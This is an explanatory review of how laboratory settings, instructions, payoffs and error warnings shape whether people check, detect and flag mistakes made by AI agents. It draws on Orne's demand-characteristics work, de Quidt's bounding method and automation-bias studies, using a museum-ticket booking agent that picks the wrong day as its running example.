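# Demand characteristics and instructed error-seeking in laboratory studies of AI agent oversight

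## What an oversight experiment measures and how its setting can change it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task for a user by acting on software, files or websites. Agents make mistakes, and the common safeguard is a person who reviews the agent's work and steps in when something seems wrong. Researchers test that safeguard in agent oversight experiments by giving people an agent that makes a mistake and recording whether they notice. But participants know they are in a study, and that knowledge can change how hard they look for mistakes, as can what the researchers tell them and how they are paid.

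Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two museum tickets for Saturday, but the agent puts tickets for Sunday in the basket and stops at the payment page. The user may be able to edit the plan, take over the browser or refuse the payment, but has to notice the mistake first. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a similar wrong-day booking. To help users notice mistakes, agents show them a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots. In this example, one of the screenshots shows Sunday's date.

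Researchers could use the same run in three different studies. In one, participants book tickets for their own outing, and the researchers watch whether they look at the trace before paying. In another, participants see the finished run and answer the question "Is this output correct?" In a third, the researchers announce that the run contains an error and offer $20 to anyone who finds it. The share of participants who spot the wrong date would probably differ across the three studies, even though the agent, the mistake and the screenshot are the same.

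Only the booking study comes close to ordinary use, in which people use an agent for their own purposes and no researcher asks them to look for errors. The $20 study measures instructed error-seeking, in which people check the agent's work because the instructions make finding errors the task. The correctness question falls between the two because it makes participants think first about correctness without stating that anything is wrong. A user planning a weekend may be thinking mainly about other things.

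Instructed error-seeking is still worth measuring. If people who are looking for errors can't find the wrong date in the trace, people who aren't looking will hardly do better, so the $20 study gives a rough upper limit on how often people can catch errors using the trace. It is not an estimate of how often users actually catch them.

### Checking, detection and flagging

"Noticing" an error can mean checking, detection or flagging. Checking is anything a person does to find out whether the agent's action or output is right, such as opening the trace, scrolling to a screenshot or looking up a museum's hours. Detection is recognising a particular error. Flagging is reporting something as an error, rightly or wrongly.

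A user can check an agent's work and fail to detect an error. For example, she might read in the log that the agent chose Saturday and never open the screenshot. One participant in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues believed a log that listed three items in a food order when the basket held two. A user can also detect a problem and accept it, as another participant did after seeing that the agent was not on the official website and deciding to trust it anyway. People can also flag an error without checking or detecting anything. If researchers ask a hundred people whether a run contains an error, and all of them guess yes or no without looking, the researchers will collect about fifty flags and no checks.

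A change in a study's design can affect checking, detection or flagging without affecting the other two. An instruction to open the trace raises checking, but does little for detection if the relevant date is forty screenshots down. Showing that date in large type next to the payment button raises detection even among people who make no effort to check. A bonus for every report raises flagging, including flagging of correct outputs, and people's readiness to flag also changes with how often errors occur. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which compares earlier studies of people using AI advice, lists skepticism, verification and reliance in separate columns for much the same reason.

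Psychologists who studied pilots and other operators of automated equipment named some of these failures long before AI agents existed. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid instead of searching for information oneself. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not announce it, as when a user misses the museum's Saturday closure because the agent gave no warning. A commission error is following the aid's wrong recommendation although other available information contradicts it, as when the agent reports "Saturday tickets ready" and the user pays even though the page plainly shows Sunday's date.

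Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges to watch. Half also had an automated aid that prompted them about events. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave a wrong directive on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, although the researchers had told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

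A commission error doesn't show whether the person checked. The user may never have looked at the date, or she may have seen it and trusted the agent more. Skitka ran three further studies with written scenarios to tell these explanations apart. The distinction matters for reducing such errors, because prompting people to look helps only if they weren't looking.

### Orne's obliging participants

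*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) is the classic account of how a study shapes its participants' behaviour. Orne studied hypnosis and wanted a task so dull that people who were not hypnotised would refuse it or soon give up. Participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took away their watches, told them to keep working and said he would return eventually. They were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up.

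In the next version, which was meant to be worse, participants finished each sheet and then picked up an identical card telling them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on another. People still went on for several hours, and afterwards they explained that the work had a purpose, such as testing their endurance. Orne also describes asking acquaintances for a favour and then for five push-ups. They usually asked "Why?", whereas acquaintances who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?"

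These were informal pilots with three or four people in a group, so they illustrate compliance but don't measure it. Still, someone who will spend an afternoon doing arithmetic and destroying it because a researcher asked will probably also read a forty-step trace when asked to in an oversight experiment.

Orne's explanation was that participants care about the study. They hope it will contribute to science, and they want to be a "good subject", one whose behaviour supports the hypothesis. He reports that they often ask at the end whether they have ruined the experiment. They therefore treat the session partly as a puzzle, trying to work out what it is about and acting accordingly. Demand characteristics are Orne's term for the cues from which participants can infer what the researcher expects or hopes to see. These include campus rumour, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner,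 the room and the procedure itself. In an agent study, they might include a questionnaire about trust in AI just before the task, or a button labelled "Report a problem" that no commercial agent has. A demand effect is the change in behaviour that such cues cause.

Later retellings often omit two parts of Orne's account. He thought participants' response to cues was largely unconscious. He also suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose without being obvious, because a participant who sees exactly what the researcher wants may lean the other way to be honest. Obvious cues to check an agent's work could therefore make participants check less than they otherwise would.

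One common precaution is a cover story, a true or false account of the study's purpose that keeps participants' attention off what the researchers measure. Cover stories were already becoming less effective in 1962, when Orne wrote that students were so familiar with the practice that they distrusted even psychologists who were telling the truth.

An experiment on sensory deprivation gave Orne better evidence than the torn-up sheets. Earlier research had reported that isolation with little light or sound disturbs people's thinking, and Orne suspected that the trappings of those studies caused part of the effect. His participants sat for four hours without sensory deprivation, in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button. A control group of ten had no button and were told they were controls. Of 14 measures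 taken before and after, 13 differed between the groups in the predicted direction, six of them significantly at the lenient 10% level.

It is less clear how the panic button affected participants. It showed them what the researchers expected to see, but it also gave them good reason to conclude that some people panic in that room. Experiments on AI agents have the same ambiguity.

### Information, payoffs and signals

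An experiment's setting can change how participants check a system by giving them information about how likely it is to make errors. An error notice does this directly by telling participants that the system can or will make errors. Planted errors, which researchers deliberately put into the system's behaviour, also do this once participants have met a few and formed a view of the error rate (the share of cases in which the system is wrong, which visual search researchers call prevalence). People who check more because errors now seem likely aren't trying to please anyone, and they might check just as much at home if they were told the same thing and believed it.

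A setting can also change participants' incentive to find errors. A bonus rewards them for finding errors, and accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's performance to someone, makes missing one embarrassing. A setting can weaken the incentive too, since a participant who reviews a stranger's museum booking won't be affected if the date is wrong.

Finally, the setting can signal what the researcher wants, and the participant can go along with it. Only this response is a demand effect in the strict sense. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) defines demand effects as distortions from participants trying to please the experimenter by confirming the hypothesis.

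The distinction has a compact form in de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. Let ζ stand for the whole situation: who the person is, where the session takes place, what the instructions reveal, which incentives apply. In that situation the person has a natural action a(ζ), the one they would take with no thought of pleasing the experimenter. What the experimenter records is aᴸ(ζ), and the demand effect is the difference, aᴸ(ζ) − a(ζ). Now write "lab" for the study and "home" for ordinary use. The gap between the checking that researchers record and the checking that happens at home splits into two parts:

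aᴸ(lab) − a(home) = [aᴸ(lab) − a(lab)] + [a(lab) − a(home)]

The bracket containing aᴸ is the demand effect. The other, a(lab) − a(home), is the effect of different information and payoffs on a person with no wish to please the experimenter. The two can differ greatly in size. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson judge the potential impact of demand effects to be limited, but even a demand effect of zero would leave a(lab) − a(home) unchanged, so a study free of demand effects could still provide very little evidence about ordinary checking.

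Researchers define demand characteristics differently. Zizzo (2009), in *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, defines demand effects as any change in behaviour due to cues about what is appropriate, and allows that they can be purely cognitive as well as social. That definition could cover some of the effects of an error notice. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* acknowledges that others use the term for any cue that biases a result, but keeps to Orne's meaning. A systematic review, *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, points out that in Orne's original accounts participants respond to what they believe are the researcher's implicit preferences, not to explicit instructions. On that reading, a person who looks for errors because the instructions say "find the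 error" is doing the task rather than responding to demand characteristics.

The narrow sense is more useful here because it separates effects that need different remedies. A good cover story can hide what the researcher hopes to see, but it can't stop participants from learning over a run of trials that half the outputs are wrong. A single sentence often has several effects at once. For example, "The agent sometimes makes mistakes, so please review its work carefully" gives participants information about the agent, a task and a clue to what the study is about.

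### When checking is worth the trouble

A simple rule shows how information and payoffs act on checking. A person checks when

p × d × (L + B) > c

where p is the chance of an error as the person sees it, d the chance that checking exposes the error if there is one, L the loss avoided by catching it, B any payment for finding it, and c the cost of checking in time and effort. The reasoning is short. Checking pays off only if an error exists and the check exposes it, which happens with probability p × d, and the payoff is then L + B. The person bears the cost c every time.

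With invented numbers for the museum tickets:

| Situation | p | d | L | B | p × d × (L + B) | c | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own tickets, agent seems reliable | 0.02 | 0.5 | $5 | $0 | $0.05 | $0.20 | No |
| Own tickets, errors seem common | 0.5 | 0.5 | $5 | $0 | $1.25 | $0.20 | Yes |
| Own tickets, agent seems reliable, bonus on offer | 0.02 | 0.5 | $5 | $20 | $0.25 | $0.20 | Yes |
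| A stranger's tickets, errors seem common | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0.20 | No |

The user in the top row reasonably ignores the trace, because checking it would take 20 cents' worth of effort and save her an expected 5 cents. She would start checking if she put the chance of an error above 8%, or if the bonus exceeded $15. Even a perfect trace (d = 1) would raise the expected gain to only 10 cents, so better error displays will not get her to check unless they also reduce the effort of checking.

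The rule also implies that the same manipulation can have a large effect in one study and none in another. An error notice that raises p from 2% to 10% leads the museum visitor to check. With a $500 flight in place of the tickets, the expected gain is already $5 at p = 2%, so she checks with or without the notice. A null result may therefore mean only that participants started far from the threshold.

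Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea behind the rule, that people weigh the effort of verifying an AI against the benefit. In five experiments with 731 participants, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanations took less effort to check, and fewer when a correct answer paid more. Their framework adds an option to the rule above, which is to ignore the AI and do the task alone. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) also separates working alone, using AI unverified and verifying it, and it counts the effort of correcting a wrong answer as part of the effort of verifying. With an agent, the effort of correction depends on when the user checks its work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues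 (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, note that most commercial agents rarely ask for confirmation during a task, so one early error can force the user to redo all of it.

The rule leaves out habit and limited attention. People don't compute p × d before clicking "Pay", and someone who has approved fifty good bookings in a row may approve the next one out of habit. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that people, including experts, grow complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure this. Vasconcelos and colleagues set aside trust and the intrinsic reward of doing a job well. The rule also covers only one person, but in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, unverified use becomes more attractive as more of a person's neighbours take it up.

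The rule also omits the participant's wish to please the researchers, which matters in the bottom row of the table. A participant who reviews a stranger's tickets with no bonus on offer gains nothing from checking, so according to the rule they should not check, however common errors seem. Yet when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to imagine that a set of finished agent tasks was their own and to judge the answers, participants spent an average of between six and nine minutes on each task, including time spent thinking aloud. They had no tickets of their own at stake and were doing what the researchers had asked.

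## How far participants act on what they think the researcher wants

Someone who spends eight minutes reviewing a stranger's agent task may be trying to please the researchers, or may just be doing the job they agreed to do. Researchers have tried to measure the wish to please separately, and their estimates range from large to zero. The classic evidence for a large effect is Orne and Karl Scheibe's 1964 panic-button experiment.

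Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, explains why he distrusted the research on sensory deprivation. Participants typically began to hallucinate about two-thirds of the way through a session, whether it lasted eight hours or three weeks. If darkness and silence were the whole cause, the hallucinations should have started after a similar number of hours each time. Former participants told Orne's group that they had known what behaviour the researchers expected. People who only guessed how they would react in such a study produced data much like those from actual participants.

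The 1964 experiment therefore used the procedures of a deprivation study without the deprivation. *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* (Orne, 1966) describes how the researchers screened the ten people in the panic-button group for physical and emotional disorders, asked them to report anything strange they saw or smelled through a microphone, told them there was nothing to worry about and locked them in. The researchers also displayed an emergency tray of syringes and drugs. Orne reports that this group differed from the controls at the 1% significance level, although most individual measures were not significant.

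With ten people per group, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and few agent studies will contain a cue as strong as a tray of syringes. Orne's more useful point for oversight research is that when demand characteristics largely determine behaviour, the results predict behaviour only in other settings with the same demands. If participants check an agent's work mainly because the session seems to call for it, their checking rate predicts only how often people will check in other sessions of that kind.

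### Telling participants the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson (2018) looked for the same effect on a much larger scale in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*. They repeated five published political science experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 participants, and told a random subset what the researchers were looking for. In one experiment, people chose between two news items from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some participants got no explanation, some read a hint that the study was about the outlet's influence, and others were told outright that it measured whether people prefer outlets friendly to their own party. In a later survey, the researchers gave different groups opposite predictions, each with a plausible reason.

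In the first survey, the share of participants who could later identify the hypothesis rose by 14 to 19 percentage points when it was stated explicitly. The experimental results hardly changed, though, and the only change that approached statistical significance went against the hypothesis.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect by 14 points in an experiment on attitudes to war and by five points in a welfare experiment. Among participants recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, the bonus made no detectable difference.

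More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) used a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Telling participants the hypothesis changed what they believed the study was about, but not their behaviour, judgments or attitudes.

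One objection is that people can't act on a hypothesis they never took in. Mummolo and Peterson raise this themselves, since many of their participants failed to recognise a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) relays Sood's stronger claim that the demand effects didn't appear because participants were inattentive. The objection is weaker against the experiments by Woodley and colleagues, where participants' beliefs did shift. But it matters for agent studies in which a researcher sits with the participant, because that participant will probably have listened to the instructions.

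A more important difficulty for oversight is that Mummolo and Peterson measured whether knowing the hypothesis changes the difference between two experimental conditions. Suppose 30% of people open a plain trace and 40% open a redesigned one, and that a hint about the study's purpose raises both figures by 20 points. The difference is still ten points, so this test would find no demand effect, even though both checking rates are now far too high. Such null results are reassuring for a study of which of two traces people check more, but they are much less informative about how often people check.

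### Bounding the effect

The method of de Quidt and colleagues does apply to rates. Researchers usually try to hide what they want. Here they announce it, in opposite directions, and see how far behaviour moves:

1. Pick the behaviour to measure, such as opening the trace before paying, and assign participants to groups at random.
2. Ask one group for more of the behaviour than usual and another for less, keeping everything else the same. A group with no request is optional but useful.
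3. Treat the two groups' averages as an upper and a lower bound on what people would do with no thought of pleasing anyone.

In the notation used earlier, a(ζ) is that natural action and aᴸ(ζ) is what researchers record in an ordinary session. Write a⁺(ζ) for the average after a request for more and a⁻(ζ) for the average after a request for less. The method then needs two inequalities:

a⁻(ζ) ≤ aᴸ(ζ) ≤ a⁺(ζ)

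a⁻(ζ) ≤ a(ζ) ≤ a⁺(ζ)

De Quidt and colleagues call the upper line monotonicity. It rules out people who, on balance, defy the request, and researchers can test it. In one experiment, about 1,000 people did a task twice, the second time with a request. Roughly 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% moved the other way.

The lower line, bounding, is beyond direct testing because nobody observes a(ζ). It holds if the request tells participants more about the researchers' wishes than the rest of the study does. De Quidt and colleagues show why with a small model. Put a participant's belief on a scale from −1, certain that the researchers want less checking, to +1, certain that they want more. Let q be the strength of the cues already in the study, which favour checking, and r the strength of a request to check less, both between 0 and 1. The resulting belief is

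(q − r) / (1 − q × r)

With q = 0.6 and r = 0.4, this comes to about +0.26. The participant still thinks the researchers want more checking, so the group asked to check less will check more than it naturally would, and its average is not a lower bound on natural checking. With r = 0.8, the belief falls to about −0.38 and the average is a lower bound. An oversight study whose instructions say "find the error" has a q close to 1, and a sentence saying that the researchers expect less checking will hardly outweigh that. The method is therefore better suited to studies that resemble ordinary use than to studies of instructed error-seeking.

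It also assumes that the request doesn't change the task, which is doubtful for checking. People who hear that the researchers expect extra checking may infer that the agent is unreliable. They would then check more for reasons unrelated to pleasing the researchers, which would raise the upper figure and make the bounds wider than necessary. The opposite request is riskier, because someone asked to check less than usual may suspect a trick and check more, which could put the lower figure above the natural rate.

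De Quidt and colleagues ran the procedure on 11 standard economics tasks with about 19,000 participants. In the weak request, they told participants only that they expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more, or less, than they normally would. The gap between those told "more" and those told "less" averaged 0.13 standard deviations and was often indistinguishable from zero. The strong request began "You will do us a favor if you", and the average gap rose to about 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06. Both wordings shifted participants' stated beliefs about the study's aim by similar amounts, so being asked for a favour evidently has an effect beyond telling participants what the researchers expect, perhaps because it makes the wish seem more certain or more important.

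De Quidt and colleagues think the weak request is already more informative than the cues in a typical study, and therefore sufficient for most purposes. They go further in a later review with other co-authors, concluding that good design normally deals with the problem and that bounding works well where doubts remain.

### A worked example with checking rates

In a hypothetical study, 600 people each use an agent to book museum tickets. The researchers ask 200 of them to check the agent's work less than they normally would, give another 200 no instructions about checking, and ask the last 200 to check more than they normally would. Before paying, 22% of the first group open the trace, compared with 30% of the second and 42% of the third.

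If the assumptions hold, the natural rate in this session lies between 22% and 42%. The wish to please may therefore have raised the recorded rate of 30% by up to eight points, or lowered it by up to 12. This range rules out both the claim that most people in this session would check without prompting and the claim that almost nobody would.

The bounds give no reason to prefer any one value within the range, including the midpoint of 32% or the 30% from the group without a request. Sampling error widens the range, and with 200 people per group a 95% confidence interval for the natural rate would run from about 17% to 48%.

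The bounds are wider for comparisons between designs. Say that a redesigned trace gives 35%, 45% and 58% in the same three conditions. The recorded improvement is 15 points, from 30% to 45%. The lowest improvement consistent with the bounds is the redesign's lower figure minus the original's upper one, 35 − 42 = −7 points, and the highest is 58 − 22 = 36 points. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that the redesign reduced checking. This calculation is cautious because it allows for demand effects in opposite directions in the two groups. When de Quidt and colleagues applied it to the effect of pay on effort, the recorded effect of 0.69 standard deviations had bounds of 0.67 and 0.75 with weak requests, and 0.23 and 1.21 with strong ones.

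The bounds also don't apply to ordinary use, because they surround a(lab) and not a(home). If participants have already seen five wrong bookings out of ten, 22% to 42% is the range for people who think the agent fails half the time. A user at home with a more reliable agent might open the trace on only 3% of bookings, which would be consistent with the experiment.

### Effects that differ in size and direction

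The average demand effect is a poor guide to the effect in any one study. In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately varied explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues shifted responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.46 and 0.89 standard deviations (the prediction interval). The spread they report implies that the cues would push people away from the hypothesis in roughly a quarter of cases.

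When 30% of people check, one standard deviation of that yes-or-no measure is about 46 percentage points. Converted roughly to this scale, the average effect would raise checking from 30% to about 40%, and the ends of the prediction interval would put it at about 9% and 71%. These figures are only illustrations, because Coles and colleagues didn't study people checking the work of AI agents, but they show that the effect in a single experiment could be large even though the average is small. On the same scale, the gap from the weak requests of de Quidt and colleagues would be about six points, and the gap from the strong ones about 27.

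Research on how people use computers gives more direct grounds for concern. Dell and colleagues, in *Yours is better!* (2012), interviewed 450 people in Bangalore about pairs of video players on mobile phones. The interviewer presented one player as his own work, even when the two clips were identical. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's player, and about five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. A researcher who sits beside a participant and introduces "our agent" creates a similar situation. Demand in an oversight study therefore doesn't always favour finding errors, since the polite response may be to trust the agent and check less.

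Preferences are easy to influence, and Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025) dispute researchers' frequent assumption that performance is not. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, they argue that experimenters leave demand characteristics uncontrolled because computerised procedures seem immune to them, especially when the outcome is an objective measure such as performance. They conclude from their own two experiments, one of them on typing text, that demand characteristics matter in human–computer research too.

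An older experiment by Gustafson and Orne, which Orne recounts, found that what students were told affected a response that people can't easily control. The students tried to hide the number on a card from a lie detector that recorded the electrical response of their skin. The researchers told one group that only psychopaths and habitual liars can fool the machine, so these students hoped to be caught. They told the other group that intelligent, mature people can fool it, so these students hoped to escape detection. After the first round, the researchers told students at random that the machine had or hadn't caught them. In the next round, students who had been told what they hoped to hear gave weaker responses and were harder to catch.

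Students in a laboratory study hoped to be caught, but criminal suspects presumably hope to avoid it, so the results were misleading about real interrogations. Participants in an oversight study may likewise hope to show how perceptive they are, even if they would only want their tickets when using an agent to buy them at home.

### From agreeable answers to effortful checking

Reading a trace takes work, unlike stating a preference for someone's video player, so survey evidence could overstate or understate demand effects on checking. The closest evidence on effort comes from de Quidt and colleagues, who had people press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with one point per pair. Some participants earned a cent for every 100 points, and others earned only their fee. The table gives approximate average scores.

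| Payment for points | Request | Asked for less | No request | Asked for more | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weak | 1,372 | not measured | 1,324 | −0.06 |
| 1 cent per 100 | Weak | 1,876 | not measured | 1,936 | 0.08 |
| None | Strong | 1,020 | 1,364 | 1,620 | 0.78 |
| 1 cent per 100 | Strong | 1,796 | 1,904 | 1,968 | 0.23 |

Telling participants what the researchers expected had no clear effect on effort. Asking unpaid participants to work harder as a favour added about 256 points, nearly half of the 540 points that payment added. People will therefore work for a researcher's approval, at least when somebody asks them to. An instruction such as "Please review the agent's work carefully" is more like the request for a favour than the stated expectation. Orne would say that its success proves little, because following instructions is part of what people agree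 to when they take part in an experiment.

Participants who earned money for points responded far less to the favour, as the rule for when checking is worth the trouble would suggest. Add a term φ for what pleasing the researcher is worth to the participant:

p × d × (L + B) + φ > c

When a $500 flight is at stake, checking is worthwhile even without φ. When the tickets belong to a stranger, φ is the only nonzero term on the left, so it determines whether participants check. Many oversight studies use tasks like the stranger's tickets. Real stakes may not solve this, since de Quidt and colleagues found that participants in tasks about sharing, investing and waiting for money were about as responsive to requests when the money was real as when it was hypothetical.

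They also estimated φ for the typing task. Being certain that the researchers wanted high effort was worth as much to participants as an extra 0.2 cents per 100 points, or about three cents over the whole session. That is too little to motivate a check that someone would need 20 cents to do. But these participants were anonymous online workers, whereas Orne's students did hours of pointless sums for an experimenter they had met. Mummolo and Peterson note that laboratory participants pick up the cues behind demand effects mainly through contact with researchers, which online surveys remove. The small online estimates are therefore weak evidence about sessions where a researcher watches the participant think aloud.

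Detection is harder to fake than checking, because a participant can choose to open the trace but can't find the wrong date just by wanting to. Orne similarly writes that demand characteristics are of relatively little concern in studies of people's best possible performance. If checking exposes an error half the time, checking rates of 22% and 42% produce detection rates of 11% and 21%. If a confusing trace exposes one error in ten, they produce about 2% and 4%, so a large demand effect on checking nearly disappears from the detection figures. Extra effort can improve the odds of detection somewhat, since a keen participant may read all forty screenshots where others read three, but it won't help if no screenshot shows the date.

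Flagging an error takes no more effort than answering a survey question, so the wish to please can affect it just as easily. Dell's interviewees expressed a preference between identical clips, and people may be just as ready to flag a correct booking as wrong.

Mummolo and Peterson think researchers put too much effort into hiding their hypotheses, but they still see uses for a cover story. One of their examples is an experiment in which McConnell and colleagues counted how many errors people corrected in a paid copyediting job. Participants were told that the text came from the website of a software company that their employers hoped to launch. The number of corrections was a valid measure of how carefully participants worked only if they believed the job was real.

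## Telling participants that the system makes errors

Telling participants that the system makes errors draws their attention to errors, which a cover story is meant to avoid. A plain statement of this kind has had weak effects in most experiments, even though it should increase checking by making errors seem more likely and by hinting at what the researcher wants. Researchers have had better results by explaining how people come to miss errors or by letting participants encounter some.

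### Students who expected errors and still missed them

In the first of the NASA flight experiments described earlier, students with the automated aid often missed events that it failed to announce and followed most of its wrong directives, although Skitka had warned them that it could fail. (Skitka also gives their result on the unannounced events as 65% correct, but the average of 2.44 misses out of six is 59% correct.)

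The students remembered the warning and took it seriously, but they still relied on the aid. In a questionnaire afterwards, all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. Only three of the 40 called the aid completely reliable, and even they estimated that it had failed some of the time. On average, the students thought that the aid announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right. The true figure was 94% for both, so they thought it failed about three times as often as it did.

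Some of that reliance was sensible. Students without the aid had to watch the gauges and map, because nothing else would alert them to any of the 100 events. For students with the aid, watching could help only with the events the aid missed. It missed six, though the students estimated about 19. They also had to use a joystick to keep a moving target centred at the same time, which took constant attention. Overall, they did better than students without the aid, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events compared with 83.68.

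The experiment is an incomplete test of error notices because no group used the aid without a warning. Unwarned students might have missed five of the six events. The questionnaire offers a hint that beliefs about errors mattered, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text describes these students as the ones who found the aid most reliable, but they were rating how often it went wrong, so they must have found it least reliable. The causation could also run the other way, because students who caught the wrong directives would remember more of them.

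### Warnings on chatbots

Many users of AI systems also expect errors before anyone warns them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Only 11% found its results very trustworthy. A line under the chat window reading "AI can make mistakes" gives such people little new information, so it should barely change how likely they think an error is.

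Kelley and colleagues also had respondents highlight the words they liked and disliked in sample statements about AI. General warnings about mistakes were unpopular, and guidance to check results and give feedback was more popular, but liking a statement does not show that it would change what people do. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked at least some of the time, though that figure depends on their memory and on what they count as checking.

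According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt and have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial covered by the review (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), medical students worked on diagnoses with ChatGPT, with or without the standard warning that it can make mistakes. The warning made no detectable difference to how they took its advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) tried to discredit AI as a source before participants read its output. Participants trusted AI less in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them about as much as before.

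Bo and colleagues (2025) had more success, but it was limited. They gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and numerical estimates and compared three interventions, including a disclaimer that stayed on screen. Each intervention reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but participants generally got no better at telling good advice from bad, and some grew more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

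These experiments don't resolve the question about checking. The review classifies all three as studies of reliance, meaning that they recorded whether the AI's output affected people's answers or beliefs, not whether people tried to verify it. Their results therefore don't distinguish a student who rejects a diagnosis on a hunch from one who consults a textbook first.

### Ordering people to verify, and explaining why they don't

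Skitka's second flight experiment compared an order to verify with an explanation of the errors people make. Its 144 students formed 96 crews, half of them pairs and half people working alone. All of them heard a warning like the one in the first experiment. Beyond that, the instructions differed:

- Some crews learned that they *could* check the aid's directives against the gauges and map.
- Others learned that they *must* check every directive.
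- A third group had the same order, along with an explanation that people tend to rely too much on such aids. The researchers described omission and commission errors to this group and how to prevent them.

For half the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared on screen with each directive.

Crews who could verify made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six. Those who had to verify made 3.31, and those who also heard the explanation made 2.59. Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second crew member had any effect. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and nothing the researchers tried changed them significantly.

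Skitka reports that the explanation group differed significantly from both of the others, but the published standard deviations support the difference from "can verify" better than the difference from "must verify". If the crews were evenly divided, a rough 95% confidence interval for the benefit of the explanation is 0.4 to 2.1 errors over "can verify" and −0.2 to 1.7 over "must verify". The interval for the benefit of "must" over "can" is −0.4 to 1.5, so an order to verify may have helped a little, but the experiment was too small to show it.

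The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that, because even crews who had been told about commission errors still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

### Checking without seeing

An order to verify may achieve so little partly because people can obey it without noticing anything. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis by clicking to display readings such as gas flow. The software logged every click.

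In their first experiment, 18 participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and 11 of them had called up every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Once the readings contradicted the diagnosis, participants who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it did not. In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked participants what they had seen. Five had followed the wrong diagnosis after a complete check, and four of them couldn't correctly recall the evidence. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower.

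Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In an agent study, a participant might open the screenshot of the museum booking as instructed, look at Sunday's date without noticing that it is wrong, and pay. A click log would record that the participant had made every required check.

An explanation of commission errors gives people something to look for, such as a gauge that contradicts the directive. It may also make checking easier. For the museum visitor in the earlier example, checking the trace took 20 cents' worth of effort. A general notice that doubles her estimate of the chance of an error from 2% to 4% raises the expected gain from 5 to 10 cents, still less than the effort required. Suppose the notice instead says that the agent sometimes picks the wrong day and that the date appears beside the payment button. Wrong dates might account for only half of all errors, a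 chance of 1%, but a glance takes perhaps 2 cents' worth of effort and would catch 95% of them. With $5 at stake, as before, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.95 × $5, or nearly 5 cents, so looking is worthwhile. If she checks only the date, she would still miss other errors, such as an order for three tickets instead of two.

Some direct evidence supports specific notices. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail, which improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, which also reviews this work, describes such targeted information as promising but the evidence as still limited.

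The explanation in Skitka's experiment was less useful against omission errors, probably because nothing on screen showed students when to check for them. When a wrong directive appeared, students who remembered the explanation could check the gauge. To catch an event that the aid failed to announce, they would have had to keep watching the gauges while steering. The "Verify" prompt couldn't help with these events because it appeared only with directives.

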